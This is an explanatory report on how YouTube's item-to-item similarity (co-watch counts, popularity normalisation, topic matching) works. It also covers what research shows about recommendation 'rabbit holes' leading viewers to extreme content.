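# Item-to-item similarity in video recommendation and exposure to extreme content

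## What item-to-item similarity is, and what "rabbit hole" means

Item-to-item similarity is a score for how closely one item in a catalogue relates to another. A video platform uses this score to help choose which videos to recommend to someone watching a particular video. Two videos can score high because the same people watch them, because they cover the same subject, or for both reasons. Since 2018, critics of YouTube have argued that its recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones within a few clicks, a path popularly called a "rabbit hole".

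### How YouTube chooses what to show

A recommender is the software that makes these choices. YouTube's has billions of videos to sort through, too many to score individually each time a page loads, so it works in two stages, outlined in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). Candidate generation makes a quick, rough selection, then ranking scores the selected videos and puts them in order for one viewer. Lecture slides on that paper, *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations* (del Río, 2016), put the size of the first selection at hundreds of videos. Some systems add a third stage, re-ranking, which Google's teaching page *Recommendation systems overview* describes as adjusting the order for things like freshness and variety. Similarity to another video can get a video into the first selection, but whether anyone sees it depends on the later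 stages, which may use quite different criteria.

YouTube shows a mix of suggestions on its homepage before the viewer has picked a video, and lists others in the "Up next" panel beside the video that is playing. Autoplay starts one of the "Up next" suggestions without a click. According to YouTube's help pages, the video now playing is the main signal for what to play next, while the homepage relies mostly on the viewer's watch history.

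A recommendation can be based on the current video, the viewer's history, or overall popularity. YouTube started with popularity. By its own account, in 2008 it ranked videos by views on a single "Trending" page, so a person who watched only cooking videos was shown the latest sport and music. Only recommendations that start from the current video use item-to-item similarity in the strict sense. The system takes one video and returns a list of related videos, which could be the same for every viewer. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a system that works from a viewer's history can find videos related to each one in that history and combine the results.

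The "Up next" panel combines related videos, personalised suggestions based on watch history, and more videos from the channel now playing, according to *What's "Up Next"?* (Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues, 2021). An outsider who records the panel cannot tell for certain which of these categories each video came from. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues collected their data without identifying cookies, which excluded personalised suggestions but also prevented them from studying how a viewer's preferences change the list. Most research on rabbit holes has to make a similar trade-off.

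### Links and hops

The older and better-known way to compute similarity uses shared viewing. Amazon developed it in 1998, and Greg Linden pointed out in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm* (2011) that YouTube had adopted a variant. The method uses the co-watch count, the number of viewing sessions in which people watched both of two given videos. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a Google demonstration, notes that shared viewing works very well for fairly popular videos, but that a new or obscure video has no viewing record to compare. Content-based similarity avoids this problem by using what the video contains, such as its title, speech and images.

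Content-based methods link videos on similar subjects, whereas co-watch methods can link videos on unrelated subjects if the same people watch them. YouTube's own example is a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos also like jazz. Co-watching could likewise link a fitness video to a political rant if enough of the same people watched both, even if no one at the company intended it.

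Someone watching a video on baking sourdough bread might see suggestions for a kneading lesson, an oven review and a tour of an old flour mill. If we draw an arrow from the bread video to each suggestion, then do the same for each suggestion in turn, we get a related-video graph. Following one arrow is a hop, and the starting video is the seed. The mill tour might lead to a film on restoring water wheels, and that film to one on steam engines. Each hop connects two related videos, but the steam engine film has nothing to do with baking bread.

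These graphs grow fast. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues took 20 search results a day for a single keyword, recorded the top five recommendations for each, and went three hops deep. That gives 20 × (5 + 25 + 125), or up to 3,100 recommendations a day. With so many recommendations, finding an extreme video within a few hops of an ordinary one is not very surprising. It is more informative to measure how often a viewer would actually reach it.

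### How the claim arose

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci brought the argument to a wide public in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), an essay for the New York Times. She described watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign to check some quotations, after which YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened a second account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended videos claiming that the US government was behind the attacks of September 11. She saw the same pattern with harmless topics. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Her explanation was that YouTube earns more the longer people stay, and that its algorithm seemed to promote stronger material because it keeps them watching.

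*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) places Tufekci among the earliest to make this case. Her evidence was thin, and she wrote that good data were hard to come by. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her exercise informal and unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. The Journal had worked with Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, and Tufekci also cited his tracking of recommendations, so much of the early support relied on one person.

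A year later, the New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), by the reporter Kevin Roose, illustrated the claim with the story of Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout who said he "fell down the alt-right rabbit hole". (The alt-right was a loose movement that presented white nationalism with internet-style irony.) In late 2014 YouTube recommended Cain a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk-show host with a political agenda. By 2016 Cain was watching nearly 4,000 videos a year, and most of the media he consumed came from far-right channels. Around 2018 YouTube began recommending left-wing videos to him, which eventually won him over.

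Roose had Cain's full history, a log of more than 12,000 videos, which is much more reliable than memory. But the log doesn't show which recommendations Cain ignored. Cain also came to Roose's attention because he had been through a conversion, so his case makes the process believable but can't show how common it is. YouTube officials told Roose that in their internal tests, viewers of an extreme video got more moderate suggestions on average, but they declined to share the data.

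### Staying, narrowing and escalating

Tufekci's jogging example contains three separate claims about recommendations: they stay on the subject of running, they may narrow until everything else drops out of the list, and they escalate from a jog round the park to a hundred-mile race. "Rabbit hole" can mean any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Suppose every video has a score for political slant, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Recommendations stay if the videos listed beside a +1 video tend to score near +1. They narrow if the spread of scores within the list shrinks from hop to hop. They escalate if the scores move further and further from 0. Recommendations can easily stay and narrow without escalating, as when a viewer who starts on centrist news is shown more and more of it.

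Researchers have used "rabbit hole" in more than one of these senses, sometimes within the same team. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) uses "content rabbit holes" for cases where the slant of the current or recent video shapes what YouTube recommends next, and "radicalization pathways" for recommendations that grow both narrower and more extreme. It reports strong evidence of content rabbit holes and, on average, no evidence of radicalization pathways. The same group's 2022 Brookings article on an earlier analysis, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, used "rabbit hole" for recommendations that were both extreme (more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all those recorded) and narrow (a variance below 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2). By that definition, 14 of 527 participants, about 3%,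 ended up in a rabbit hole. The definition changed more than the finding did, though someone comparing the headlines might think the finding had reversed.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, built a stricter test for real browsing. They sorted channels into mainstream media, "alternative", "extremist" and other, then applied four conditions in turn. The viewer had to follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video (7.3% of participants did so at least once), and the click had to move them to a more extreme type of channel (5.4%). The viewer also could not subscribe to that channel (4.7%) or to any other of its type (3.0%). The test is lenient in one respect, because a single click can satisfy it, whereas Tufekci and Cain both described a long progression towards more extreme videos.

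This report uses "content rabbit hole" for a series of recommendations that shares the subject or slant of the current video, and "radicalization pathway" for a series that grows steadily more extreme.

### Arriving and being kept

Another distinction cuts across these. A viewer may rarely arrive at extreme videos and still, once there, find mostly more of the same.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose one in a hundred recommendations beside ordinary videos leads to an extreme one, and half of those beside extreme videos lead to another. For a person clicking at random, about one video in fifty would be extreme, and each run of extreme videos would last two videos on average. If nine in ten recommendations beside extreme videos led to another, the average run would last ten videos and one video in eleven would be extreme, even though the chance of reaching an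 extreme video from an ordinary one would still be one in a hundred.

Real measurements show a similar pattern. *MythTriage* (2025) covers YouTube videos that spread myths about opioid addiction. These videos made up 4.9% of recommendations at the first hop and only 0.3% at the fifth, so the walks mostly led to other videos. Over the same hops, the share of recommendations beside myth videos that led to another myth video rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. The second trend is based on a small number of videos and should be treated with some caution, but it shows how a study could report either "fewer myths with every hop" or "a growing trap" from the same data. In the browsing that Chen and colleagues recorded, 47.9% of recommendations beside alternative videos led to another alternative video, and 41.1% of those beside extremist videos led to another extremist video. Recommendations to either type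 were very rare beside all other videos, which accounted for about 97% of views. Subscribers received a large part of the recommendations to alternative and extremist videos, so these percentages reflect the viewers as well as the videos.

Extreme material can also be present from the start. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran over 12,000 automated sessions in the French news section of YouTube before the 2022 presidential election. Each session began with no viewing history, played a random video and let autoplay choose four more. Politicians of the far left and far right already accounted for the vast majority of politically labelled recommendations at the first step, and this barely changed in later steps, so there was hardly any escalation. The initial imbalance may simply reflect who was posting videos, but Figeac and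 colleagues say their design cannot settle this.

None of this is about what viewers believe. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) separates what the platform recommends, what people then choose to watch, and whether watching it changes their attitudes. Most studies of rabbit holes measure only the recommendations or the viewing choices.

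### What counts as extreme

Every figure above depends on somebody's decision about which videos are extreme, and the decisions differ a good deal.

The most common way to identify extreme content is to use a list of channels. Chen and colleagues merged lists from earlier researchers into a group of 322 "alternative" channels, which they defined as channels that try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. Only 68 of these appeared on two of the three source lists, and nine appeared on all three. Their 290 "extremist" channels came from academics, a journalist and watchdog groups, and 36.2% appeared on at least two lists. Most channels in each group therefore appeared on only one list, even though the specialists who compiled the lists were looking for much the same content.

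The podcaster Joe Rogan is on all three lists of alternative channels and accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on those channels. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) classifies Rogan as part of the "intellectual dark web", a loose set of commentators hostile to progressive politics. It reports about 6.1 billion views for his two channels, compared with a total of about 107 million for the five alt-right channels in the same table. Whether a study counts Rogan as a step towards extremism therefore changes the order of magnitude of the audience it measures.

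A channel list also gives every video on a channel the same label. Molyneux is on the extremist list of Chen and colleagues, so the self-help video that started Cain off would count as extremist viewing regardless of its content. That may be the right label, given where the video led. But it means Cain reached extremist content in one hop, when it would have taken him many more if each video were labeled by its own content.

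Other teams avoid lists of this kind. The Brookings article estimates slant from the videos people shared in 1,230 political forums on Reddit, a discussion site, and uses a language model trained on those estimates to score other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions. This measures left and right, which is not quite the same as extremity, so a fierce but conventional campaign speech could score further from the center than a video by a softly spoken racist. Figeac and colleagues used party membership, which is easy to check but counts everything a far-left politician posts as far left, however mild. In the audit described in Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*, the "problematic" channels include those of the alt-right and QAnon, the pro-Trump conspiracy movement, but also socialist channels, which many researchers would leave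 out.

YouTube classes videos that come close to breaking its rules, but don't, as "borderline" content. Human raters judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and software extends their judgements to the rest of the site. YouTube has demoted borderline videos since 2019. The category only partly overlaps with the researchers' lists. For example, YouTube classes a video claiming that orange juice cures cancer as borderline, but the video would not appear on a list of alt-right channels. An interview by Joe Rogan can count as alternative in several studies without breaking any of YouTube's rules.

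## YouTube's 2010 related-video graph: similarity from shared viewing

In 2010, YouTube's engineers published a calculation for linking videos to one another. It relied mainly on the co-watch count and used none of these labels.

### From Amazon's shop to YouTube

Early recommenders mostly compared people. They looked for customers whose purchases were similar to the shopper's and recommended whatever else those customers had bought. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, explained why this did not suit a very large shop. Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and the software had to search all those customers while the shopper waited for a page to load. The usual shortcuts, such as sampling customers, made the recommendations worse.

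Amazon compared products instead. For each product, its program finds everyone who bought it, notes what else they bought, and computes a similarity score for each of those other products. It never compares two products with no buyer in common, which saves a lot of computation. The output is a table listing the most similar products for each item in the shop. The table takes a long time to build, but the program can build it in advance. Amazon's patent application, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000), suggests doing so once a week. When a shopper arrives, the site only has to look up the lists for the few items that person has bought and merge them.

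The score has to account for popularity, because a best-seller shares customers with almost everything. In the patent application's example, products P and X have 300 buyers each, and Y has 30,000. P shares 20 buyers with X and 25 with Y, so a plain count makes Y the closer match. But one in fifteen of X's buyers also bought P, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of Y's.

Linden and colleagues describe cosine similarity as a common correction. For simple records of who bought what, it divides the number of buyers two products share by the square root of the product of their total buyer counts. That gives 20 / √(300 × 300), or 0.067, for X, and 25 / √(300 × 30,000), or 0.008, for Y. X's similarity to P is now about eight times Y's.

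Corrections like this give more weight to small counts, including those that arose by chance. The patent application therefore suggests leaving out products with fewer than about 15 buyers, and its method deletes any pair with fewer than three buyers in common. The method also counts a customer who buys 4,000 copies of one book as a single buyer, so that nobody can manipulate the results through bulk purchases.

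*The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) described much the same approach as Amazon's, with videos in place of products and viewing sessions in place of customers. It did not cite Amazon's paper. Greg Linden pointed out the omission in his blog post *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, though he was more struck that the old method had held up after another decade of research. He quoted results from YouTube's paper: recommendations from shared viewing performed at 207% of the level of the "Most Viewed" page, and recommendations accounted for about 60% of all video clicks from the homepage.

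### How the score works

Davidson and colleagues write the co-watch count of videos i and j as cᵢⱼ, and usually take it over 24 hours. The relatedness of a candidate video j to a seed video i is then

r(i, j) = cᵢⱼ / f(i, j)

where f is the popularity normalisation, a function of how often people watch the two videos overall. The simplest version they give is

f(i, j) = cᵢ · cⱼ

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the numbers of sessions that include each video. For any one seed, cᵢ is the same for every candidate, so it makes no difference to their order and only the candidate's own popularity matters. The system keeps the candidates with the highest scores, provided they are above a minimum, as the seed's related videos.

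Suppose the seed is a television interview about immigration that appears in 10,000 sessions. Video A is a hit song, and video B is a rant from a fringe political channel.

| | Video A (hit song) | Video B (fringe rant) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that include the video | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Sessions shared with the seed | 500 | 40 |
| Shared sessions ÷ the video's own sessions | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
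| Cosine similarity to the seed | 0.0050 | 0.0089 |

By raw count, the song scores more than twelve times as high as the rant. Dividing by each candidate's popularity reverses the order, and the rant then scores forty times as high as the song. Cosine similarity also ranks the rant first, but with less than twice the song's score, because it divides by only the square root of the candidate's popularity.

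The simple normalisation ranks candidates by the ratio of these counts to what chance would produce. Suppose there were 100 million sessions. The song appears in 1% of them, so if it had no connection with the interview, we would expect to find it in about 100 of the interview's 10,000 sessions. It appears in 500, five times as many. We would expect the rant in only 0.2, and it appears in 40, 200 times as many. By that measure the rant is the closer match, but a site operator who wanted the most clicks might well prefer the song, because it appears in 5% of the interview's sessions and the rant in only 0.4%.

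The simple version also has a problem with rarely watched videos. If a clip appears in only two sessions, and one of them includes the interview, its score is 1 / 2, or 0.5. That is 25 times the rant's score, based on a single shared session. Requiring a minimum number of shared sessions would fix this. A minimum of 50 would remove both the clip and the rant and leave the song, while Amazon's minimum of three would remove the clip but keep the rant. A setting that has nothing to do with politics can therefore determine whether the fringe video appears beside the interview at all.

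Davidson and colleagues describe a minimum score, which works differently from a minimum count. Under the simple normalisation, the rant scores forty times higher than the song, so any minimum score that removed the rant would also remove the song. Yet they say that, with their threshold, many videos have too few viewers to get a reliable list of related videos. This suggests that the working system used a gentler normalisation or also had a minimum count. In 2014, *Up Next* proposed adding videos' topics to the data on shared viewing.

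### Less popular does not mean more extreme

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their simple normalisation favours less popular videos. Most videos with small audiences are things like school concerts and washing machine repairs, so this is not in itself a push towards fringe content. The rant scored well because a large share of its few viewers had also watched the interview. A recording of a parliamentary hearing on immigration with the same viewing figures would get the same score.

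The same correction also penalizes extreme videos that become popular. If the rant's audience grows a hundredfold, to 200,000 sessions, while the sessions it shares with the interview grow only tenfold, to 400, its score drops from 0.02 to 0.002.

A co-watch score reflects viewers' existing habits, and some versions also reflect the order in which people watch videos. Google's demonstration, *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, describes counting how many people watched the candidate video right after the seed video. If more viewers moved from mainstream videos to fringe ones than the other way, the links from mainstream to fringe would be stronger than those from fringe to mainstream.

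Links can also be one-way even though shared-viewing counts are the same in both directions, because each video can list only a limited number of related videos. Suppose the rant is on the interview's list. The rant's own list depends on what else its viewers watch. If 300 of its 2,000 sessions also include a second rant, which appears in 1,500 sessions in total, the second rant scores 300 / 1,500, or 0.2. The interview scores only 40 / 10,000, or 0.004. Twenty videos with scores like the second rant's would push the interview off a list of twenty. A viewer could then click straight from the interview to the rant but would have no direct link back.

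This seems to be the most plausible way for shared viewing alone to trap viewers. It requires a small audience that watches the same set of videos, and that audience could be model railway enthusiasts as easily as extremists.

A link can also grow stronger because YouTube displays it. If YouTube shows the rant beside the interview, and a further 1% of the interview's 10,000 sessions then include the rant, the rant gains 100 sessions, all of them shared. Its score rises from 0.02 to 140 / 2,100, or about 0.067. Engineers call this presentation bias, and Davidson and colleagues mention it as a problem that a working system has to deal with. It applies to every link, so it would also help a bread video keep its place beside another bread video.

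### Expanding the list over several hops

YouTube also used the related-video graph to make personal recommendations for its homepage. The system started from videos that a person had watched, liked or saved, and collected the related videos of each one. Davidson and colleagues found that these single-hop lists were often too narrow, matching the person's interests but containing little that was new.

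YouTube's solution was to continue for a few more hops, collecting the related videos of the related videos and pooling everything it found. If each video has 20 related videos and none overlap, one seed gives 8,420 candidates after three hops. A separate ranking step then chose from the pool based on how good each video seemed, how well it suited the viewer, and how varied the final list was.

Linden and colleagues had a similar complaint about recommenders that match products by author or subject, which tended to suggest, for example, every other book by the same writer. Engineers at both Amazon and YouTube worried about recommendations that stayed too close to what people already liked. Eight years after the YouTube paper, Tufekci worried that recommendations led people too far from what they already liked.

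The solution has some bearing on her argument, though, because the software now makes several hops for the viewer. A video three hops away from anything a person has watched can appear on the homepage even if the person never clicked on the two videos in between. Anyone who studies only the links in the "Up next" panel will miss this. But the expansion goes in every direction at once, so any extreme videos it picks up are ranked against thousands of others.

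### Where repeated hops lead

A small model can show what happens when a viewer keeps following links. Suppose every video is mainstream, borderline or extreme, and the viewer picks each next video at random from the recommendations. The links have the following made-up proportions.

| Current video | Next is mainstream | Next is borderline | Next is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 97% | 3% | 0% |
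| Borderline | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Extreme | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Mainstream videos do not link directly to extreme ones, but there is a path to them through borderline videos. Videos within each group link heavily to one another, as we would expect if the links come from similarity.

Every walker starts on a mainstream video. After one hop, 97% are still on mainstream videos and 3% are on borderline ones. At the second hop, 5% of that 3% move to extreme videos, which is 0.15% of all walkers. By the fifth hop, 0.57% are on extreme videos. The share keeps rising until it levels off near 0.85%, when as many walkers leave extreme videos at each hop as arrive. About 8.5% are then on borderline videos and the rest on mainstream ones.

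The share of walkers on an extreme video at a given hop differs from the share who have reached one by then, because some who arrived earlier have already left.

| Hop | On an extreme video at this hop | Have reached one by this hop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.80% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 0.85% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.85% | 32% |

The share of watched videos that are extreme stops growing, but the share of walkers who have seen at least one would eventually reach 100% if people never stopped watching. A critic could truthfully say that nearly a third of walkers end up seeing extreme content, and YouTube could truthfully reply that it makes up less than 1% of what they watch. Studies that measured walks report both kinds of figure. For one type of starting channel, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) reports a 10% chance of being on an "alt-lite" channel (a milder relative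 of the alt-right) at the next step and a 25% chance of having found at least one within five steps. *How over is it?* (2020) looks at videos related to incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. It reports both the number of walks that find at least one such video and the proportion of all videos found that are incel-related.

In this model too, reaching extreme videos is different from being kept there. A walker who starts on a mainstream video needs 253 hops on average to first reach an extreme one, but getting from an extreme video back to a mainstream one takes about four. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (2022) bases its measure of segregation on the way back. It treats neutral videos as the end of the walk, calculates the expected number of hops from each harmful video to a neutral one, and takes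 the largest. A high value means that people are slow to leave harmful videos.

In the model, we can change how strongly each group links to itself without changing anything else. Suppose we halve every chance of leaving a group. Mainstream videos now lead to borderline ones 1.5% of the time, for example, and borderline videos lead to mainstream ones 15% of the time and to extreme ones 2.5% of the time. Visits to extreme videos last twice as long on average but start half as often, so the share of walkers on extreme videos still levels off at 0.85%.

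Now suppose we swap two of the original numbers, so that borderline videos lead to extreme ones 30% of the time and to mainstream ones 5% of the time. Each group still links to itself as much as before. The share of walkers on extreme videos is now 3.6% at the fifth hop and levels off at about 8.3%, ten times higher than before. Similarity by itself keeps people where they are, so a steady move towards the extreme requires more links leading outward than back.

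The two can interact. If the extreme videos alone linked more heavily to one another, their share would rise, as it did in the earlier example, from one video in fifty to one in eleven. One-way links out of a mainstream video and a closely connected fringe audience could produce this pattern.

Unlike these walkers, real viewers choose what to click, and most stop long before the hundredth video, which could raise or lower the numbers. The model also assumes that the next recommendation depends only on the current video, whereas a system that uses watch history could keep suggesting extreme videos after someone has gone back to the news.

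### Whether real links lead to more popular videos

Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2019), in *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks*, found that YouTube's links led towards more popular videos, whereas we would expect them to lead towards less popular ones if YouTube had used the simple normalisation with a low minimum count. They studied 60,740 music videos by 4,435 artists on Vevo, which distributes videos for the major record companies. Every day for nine weeks in the autumn of 2018, they recorded how many views each video received and which other videos YouTube linked it to.

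For each video, the researchers collected the related-video panel shown to a viewer without cookies and a list of relevant videos from YouTube's public data service. The list is the same for everyone and changes less often than the panel. They built their network from the first 15 entries on the list, which is closer to pure item-to-item similarity than the panel is but still reflects much of what viewers see. The top entry on the list had an 84% chance of appearing among the first 15 videos in the panel, though only a 34% chance of appearing first.

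Wu and colleagues then divided the videos into four equal-sized groups by view count. All four groups linked most often to the most popular quarter, and every group linked disproportionately to videos in more popular groups. If popularity had no effect on links, each group would receive about a quarter of them. About a third of the videos had no incoming links from the rest of the network. *Measuring Collective Attention in Online Content*, Wu's doctoral thesis, calls this "popularity bias".

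The one-way links mostly led toward a core of videos in which a viewer could get from any video to any other by following links. On a typical day, this core contained 23.1% of the videos and received 82.6% of the views. Another 68.5% of the videos had a path into the core but could not be reached from it, and these received only 12.7% of the views. Just 0.35% of the videos could be reached from the core but had no path back to it. A trap like the one in the interview example would have to be among these videos.

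The sizes depend on how many links are included. When Wu and colleagues took the first 50 entries on each list instead of the first 15, the core grew to 77% of the videos. So paths back to most of the less popular videos existed, but they ran through entries so far down the list that YouTube rarely showed them in the panel.

A video's popularity only partly explains how many incoming links it had. The rank correlation between views and incoming links was 0.42, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly. A song by Becky G had 2.4 million views a day but only one incoming link, probably because she sings in Spanish and her fans mostly watch videos outside the network. The most heavily linked videos included many songs that people have kept playing for years, such as "Zombie" by the Cranberries.

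Wu and colleagues also estimated how many viewers followed the links. They had no record of clicks, so they predicted each video's daily views from its own views over the previous seven days plus a fraction of the views of each video that linked to it. They used the fraction that gave the best prediction as the strength of that link. They included only the 52,758 links that lasted throughout the nine weeks, after filling short gaps. By their estimate, links from other videos in the network supplied 31.4% of an average video's views, and links to less popular videos were very weak.

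Arithmetic partly explains that last result. If one video has a million views a day and another has 10,000, at most 1% of the first video's viewers can have gone on to the second, even if every view of the second came from the first. The low estimates describe fairly well where viewers went, but they add little evidence about how YouTube chose its links.

The lasting links strongly support the idea that similarity keeps viewers within the same kind of content: 64.3% connected two videos by the same artist, and 83.7% connected two videos in the same genre. Only about one in ten had a matching link in the opposite direction, partly because Wu and colleagues excluded targets with fewer than 100 views a day and sources with less than 1% of the target's views.

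Some less popular artists did benefit. Wu and colleagues estimated each artist's rank with and without the views that came through the network, and found that about 40% of artists gained from it and 59% lost a little. Seventy artists gained a lot, and the rapper J-Kwon rose by as much as 26 percentile points. They conclude that recommendations can lead people to niche artists, but they use "niche" broadly, and their examples include The Police and Pharrell Williams.

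Several things could explain why these links differ from what the simple formula would produce. YouTube changed its system substantially between 2010 and 2018, and even in 2010 the simple formula was only an example. A high minimum count could also explain the difference by itself, because popular videos reach it much more easily. In the interview example, a minimum of 50 shared sessions was enough to replace the fringe rant with the hit song.

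The choice of videos matters too. Wu and colleagues dropped every link to a video outside Vevo, which left an average of six out of a possible 15 links per video. The missing links could have led to stars on other labels, such as Ed Sheeran, or to an amateur cover with 200 views. The network also contained only professional music videos, so it had none of the fringe content that worries critics. If political videos followed the same pattern, links would tend to lead from small extreme channels to larger ones, which in many cases would be mainstream. But the largest channels near an extreme video might themselves be fairly extreme, and links to more popular channels would then do little to reduce exposure to extreme content.

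The recommendations around popular videos may also cover fewer topics. *Tubes & Bubbles* (2020) sent random walkers through YouTube's recommendations and measured the variety of videos they reached. In larger recommendation graphs, the walkers reached a wider range of videos but a narrower range of categories. The paper suggests that as a video gains views, YouTube learns more about which videos are related to it, and the video's recommendations become more focused and more closely linked to each other.

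## Similarity from content: topic matching in 2014 and Semantic IDs in 2025

A new video has no co-watch counts, and a little-watched one has too few to be reliable, so much of the catalogue lacks good links. *Up Next*, a 2014 paper by Michael Bendersky and colleagues at Google, reported that people were uploading 100 hours of video to YouTube every minute. It proposed matching videos by topic as well as by co-watch counts. The researchers hoped this would also reduce the advantage that videos gain from already being recommended.

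### Matching videos by topic

The topics come from text associated with a video, such as its title and description, the uploader's keywords, common searches, playlist names and Wikipedia articles. The software does not analyse the pictures or sound. A trailer for the zombie film *World War Z*, for example, has topics for the film's title, its genre and its leading actor.

For the video now playing, W, and a candidate, R, the score is

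score(W, R) = q(R) × Σ [ c(t, W) × c(t, R) / log(1 + n(t)) ]

The sum covers every topic t that the two videos share. The weight c(t, W) measures how central the topic is to W, and c(t, R) does the same for R. The term n(t) is the number of videos on the site with that topic, so a match on a broad topic like "music" counts for less than a match on a narrow one. The system ignores the broadest topics. The term q(R) rates the candidate's quality based on factors such as its age, uploader, popularity, and likes and dislikes.

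The weights come from viewing data. To find c(t, W), the system counts how many of the other videos people watched in the same sessions as W have topic t. It does this separately for each video, so W and R can match even if nobody has watched both, for example when W's viewers and R's viewers both tend to watch videos about volcanoes.

A video with no viewers still has no weights under this method. A second method avoids the problem by learning from clicks. Bendersky and colleagues took pairs of videos that YouTube had suggested beside the same video, where the viewer clicked one and ignored the other. They gave each topic a single weight, which is higher if viewers tend to click suggestions that share that topic with the video they are watching. The score is the sum of the weights of the topics two videos share, so it works for a video uploaded a minute ago if the system can identify its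 topics.

They tested both methods on a random sample of YouTube traffic for a month in 2013. The comparison system found candidates only through shared viewing. The test systems added an equal number of candidates found by topic, and a ranking model with no information about topics ranked all the candidates together. They measured how long people kept watching in a session after clicking a related video.

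| Change in watch time | Weights from counts | Weights from clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Music | −0.64% | +0.28% |
| News | +1.61% | +3.53% |
| Science and technology | +2.43% | +3.79% |
| Pets and animals | +3.70% | +4.16% |
| Videos under a month old | +0.99% | +3.34% |
| Videos over a year old | +0.87% | +1.06% |

Across all videos, the click-based method raised watch time by 1.3%. Pet videos, many of which have very few viewers, gained most, while music gained least, probably because popular songs already have plenty of co-watch data. The click-based method did particularly well with new videos, as we would expect if the other method had too little viewing data to set its weights.

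News gained nearly three times the average, so topic matching was most useful in some of the areas where critics later worried about extreme content. The results show that topic links kept people watching. But because the system was built for an experiment, the results don't show how much YouTube came to rely on those links.

### Same topic, opposite stance

Topic matching has an obvious weakness with political videos, because people who disagree about something are usually talking about the same thing.

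Suppose the seed is a rebuttal in which a scholar argues that the Islamic State's caliphate has no basis in Islamic law. About 10,000 videos on the site have the topic "caliphate" and a million have "Islam", so the base-10 logarithms of these counts are 4 and 6. If we give every candidate a quality rating of 1, the scores might look like this.

| | Weight of "caliphate" | Weight of "Islam" | Score against the seed |
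|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: scholar's rebuttal | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| News report from Syria | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Propaganda video | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Second rebuttal | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The propaganda video scores more than twice as high as the news report because it sticks more closely to the two topics. The second rebuttal gets the same score as the propaganda because the sum doesn't depend on which side a video takes. The quality rating might separate them if viewers dislike the propaganda or its uploader has a poor record, and the later ranking stage might too. Learning the weights from clicks wouldn't solve the problem, because each topic has one weight for everybody.

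A system based on shared viewing would link the rebuttal and the propaganda only if enough people watched both. This happens, for example, when a group's supporters argue in the comments on videos that criticise it. Topic matching can link the two even if they share no viewers.

Apart from the quality rating, the score is the same in both directions, so a rebuttal is as likely to be a candidate for someone watching the propaganda as the propaganda is for someone watching the rebuttal. But if there were fifty propaganda videos for every rebuttal, propaganda would take up most of both viewers' candidate lists.

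Schmitt, Rieger and colleagues (2018), in *Counter-messages as Prevention or Promotion of Extremism?!*, looked for this problem around two campaigns. In #WhatIS, run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, popular YouTubers explained terms such as "caliphate" and "halal" in eight videos. ExitUSA, an American campaign with four videos, encouraged people to leave white supremacist groups. In March 2017, the researchers collected the videos that YouTube's public data service listed as related to each campaign video, and then the videos related to those. This gave them 11,954 videos for #WhatIS and 6,699 for ExitUSA. They used software to sort each set into clusters of closely linked videos, then examined a random 30% of each cluster themselves.

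Two of the #WhatIS videos were in the largest cluster, where nearly half of the videos were extremist, and two more were in a cluster where about 17% were extremist. The other four were in clusters of mostly comedy, lifestyle and educational videos, with little extremist content. Islamist propaganda in the two clusters where it was most common made up about 16% of the whole #WhatIS network. All four ExitUSA videos were in one cluster, where right-wing and Islamist propaganda made up about 4.6% of the videos. If we add hate speech and conspiracy theories and weight every cluster by its size, roughly 7% of the ExitUSA network was extremist.

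These percentages depend on a broad definition. YouTube had usually removed explicitly violent videos already, and the Islamist category included videos that taught a very strict or radical understanding of Islam. The percentages also don't measure a viewer's chance of encountering an extremist video, since each video counts once whether it was first on a list or sixtieth. Schmitt and colleagues warn that people can easily come across such videos within two clicks, but they collected only videos within two clicks, so this was true of every video in the network.

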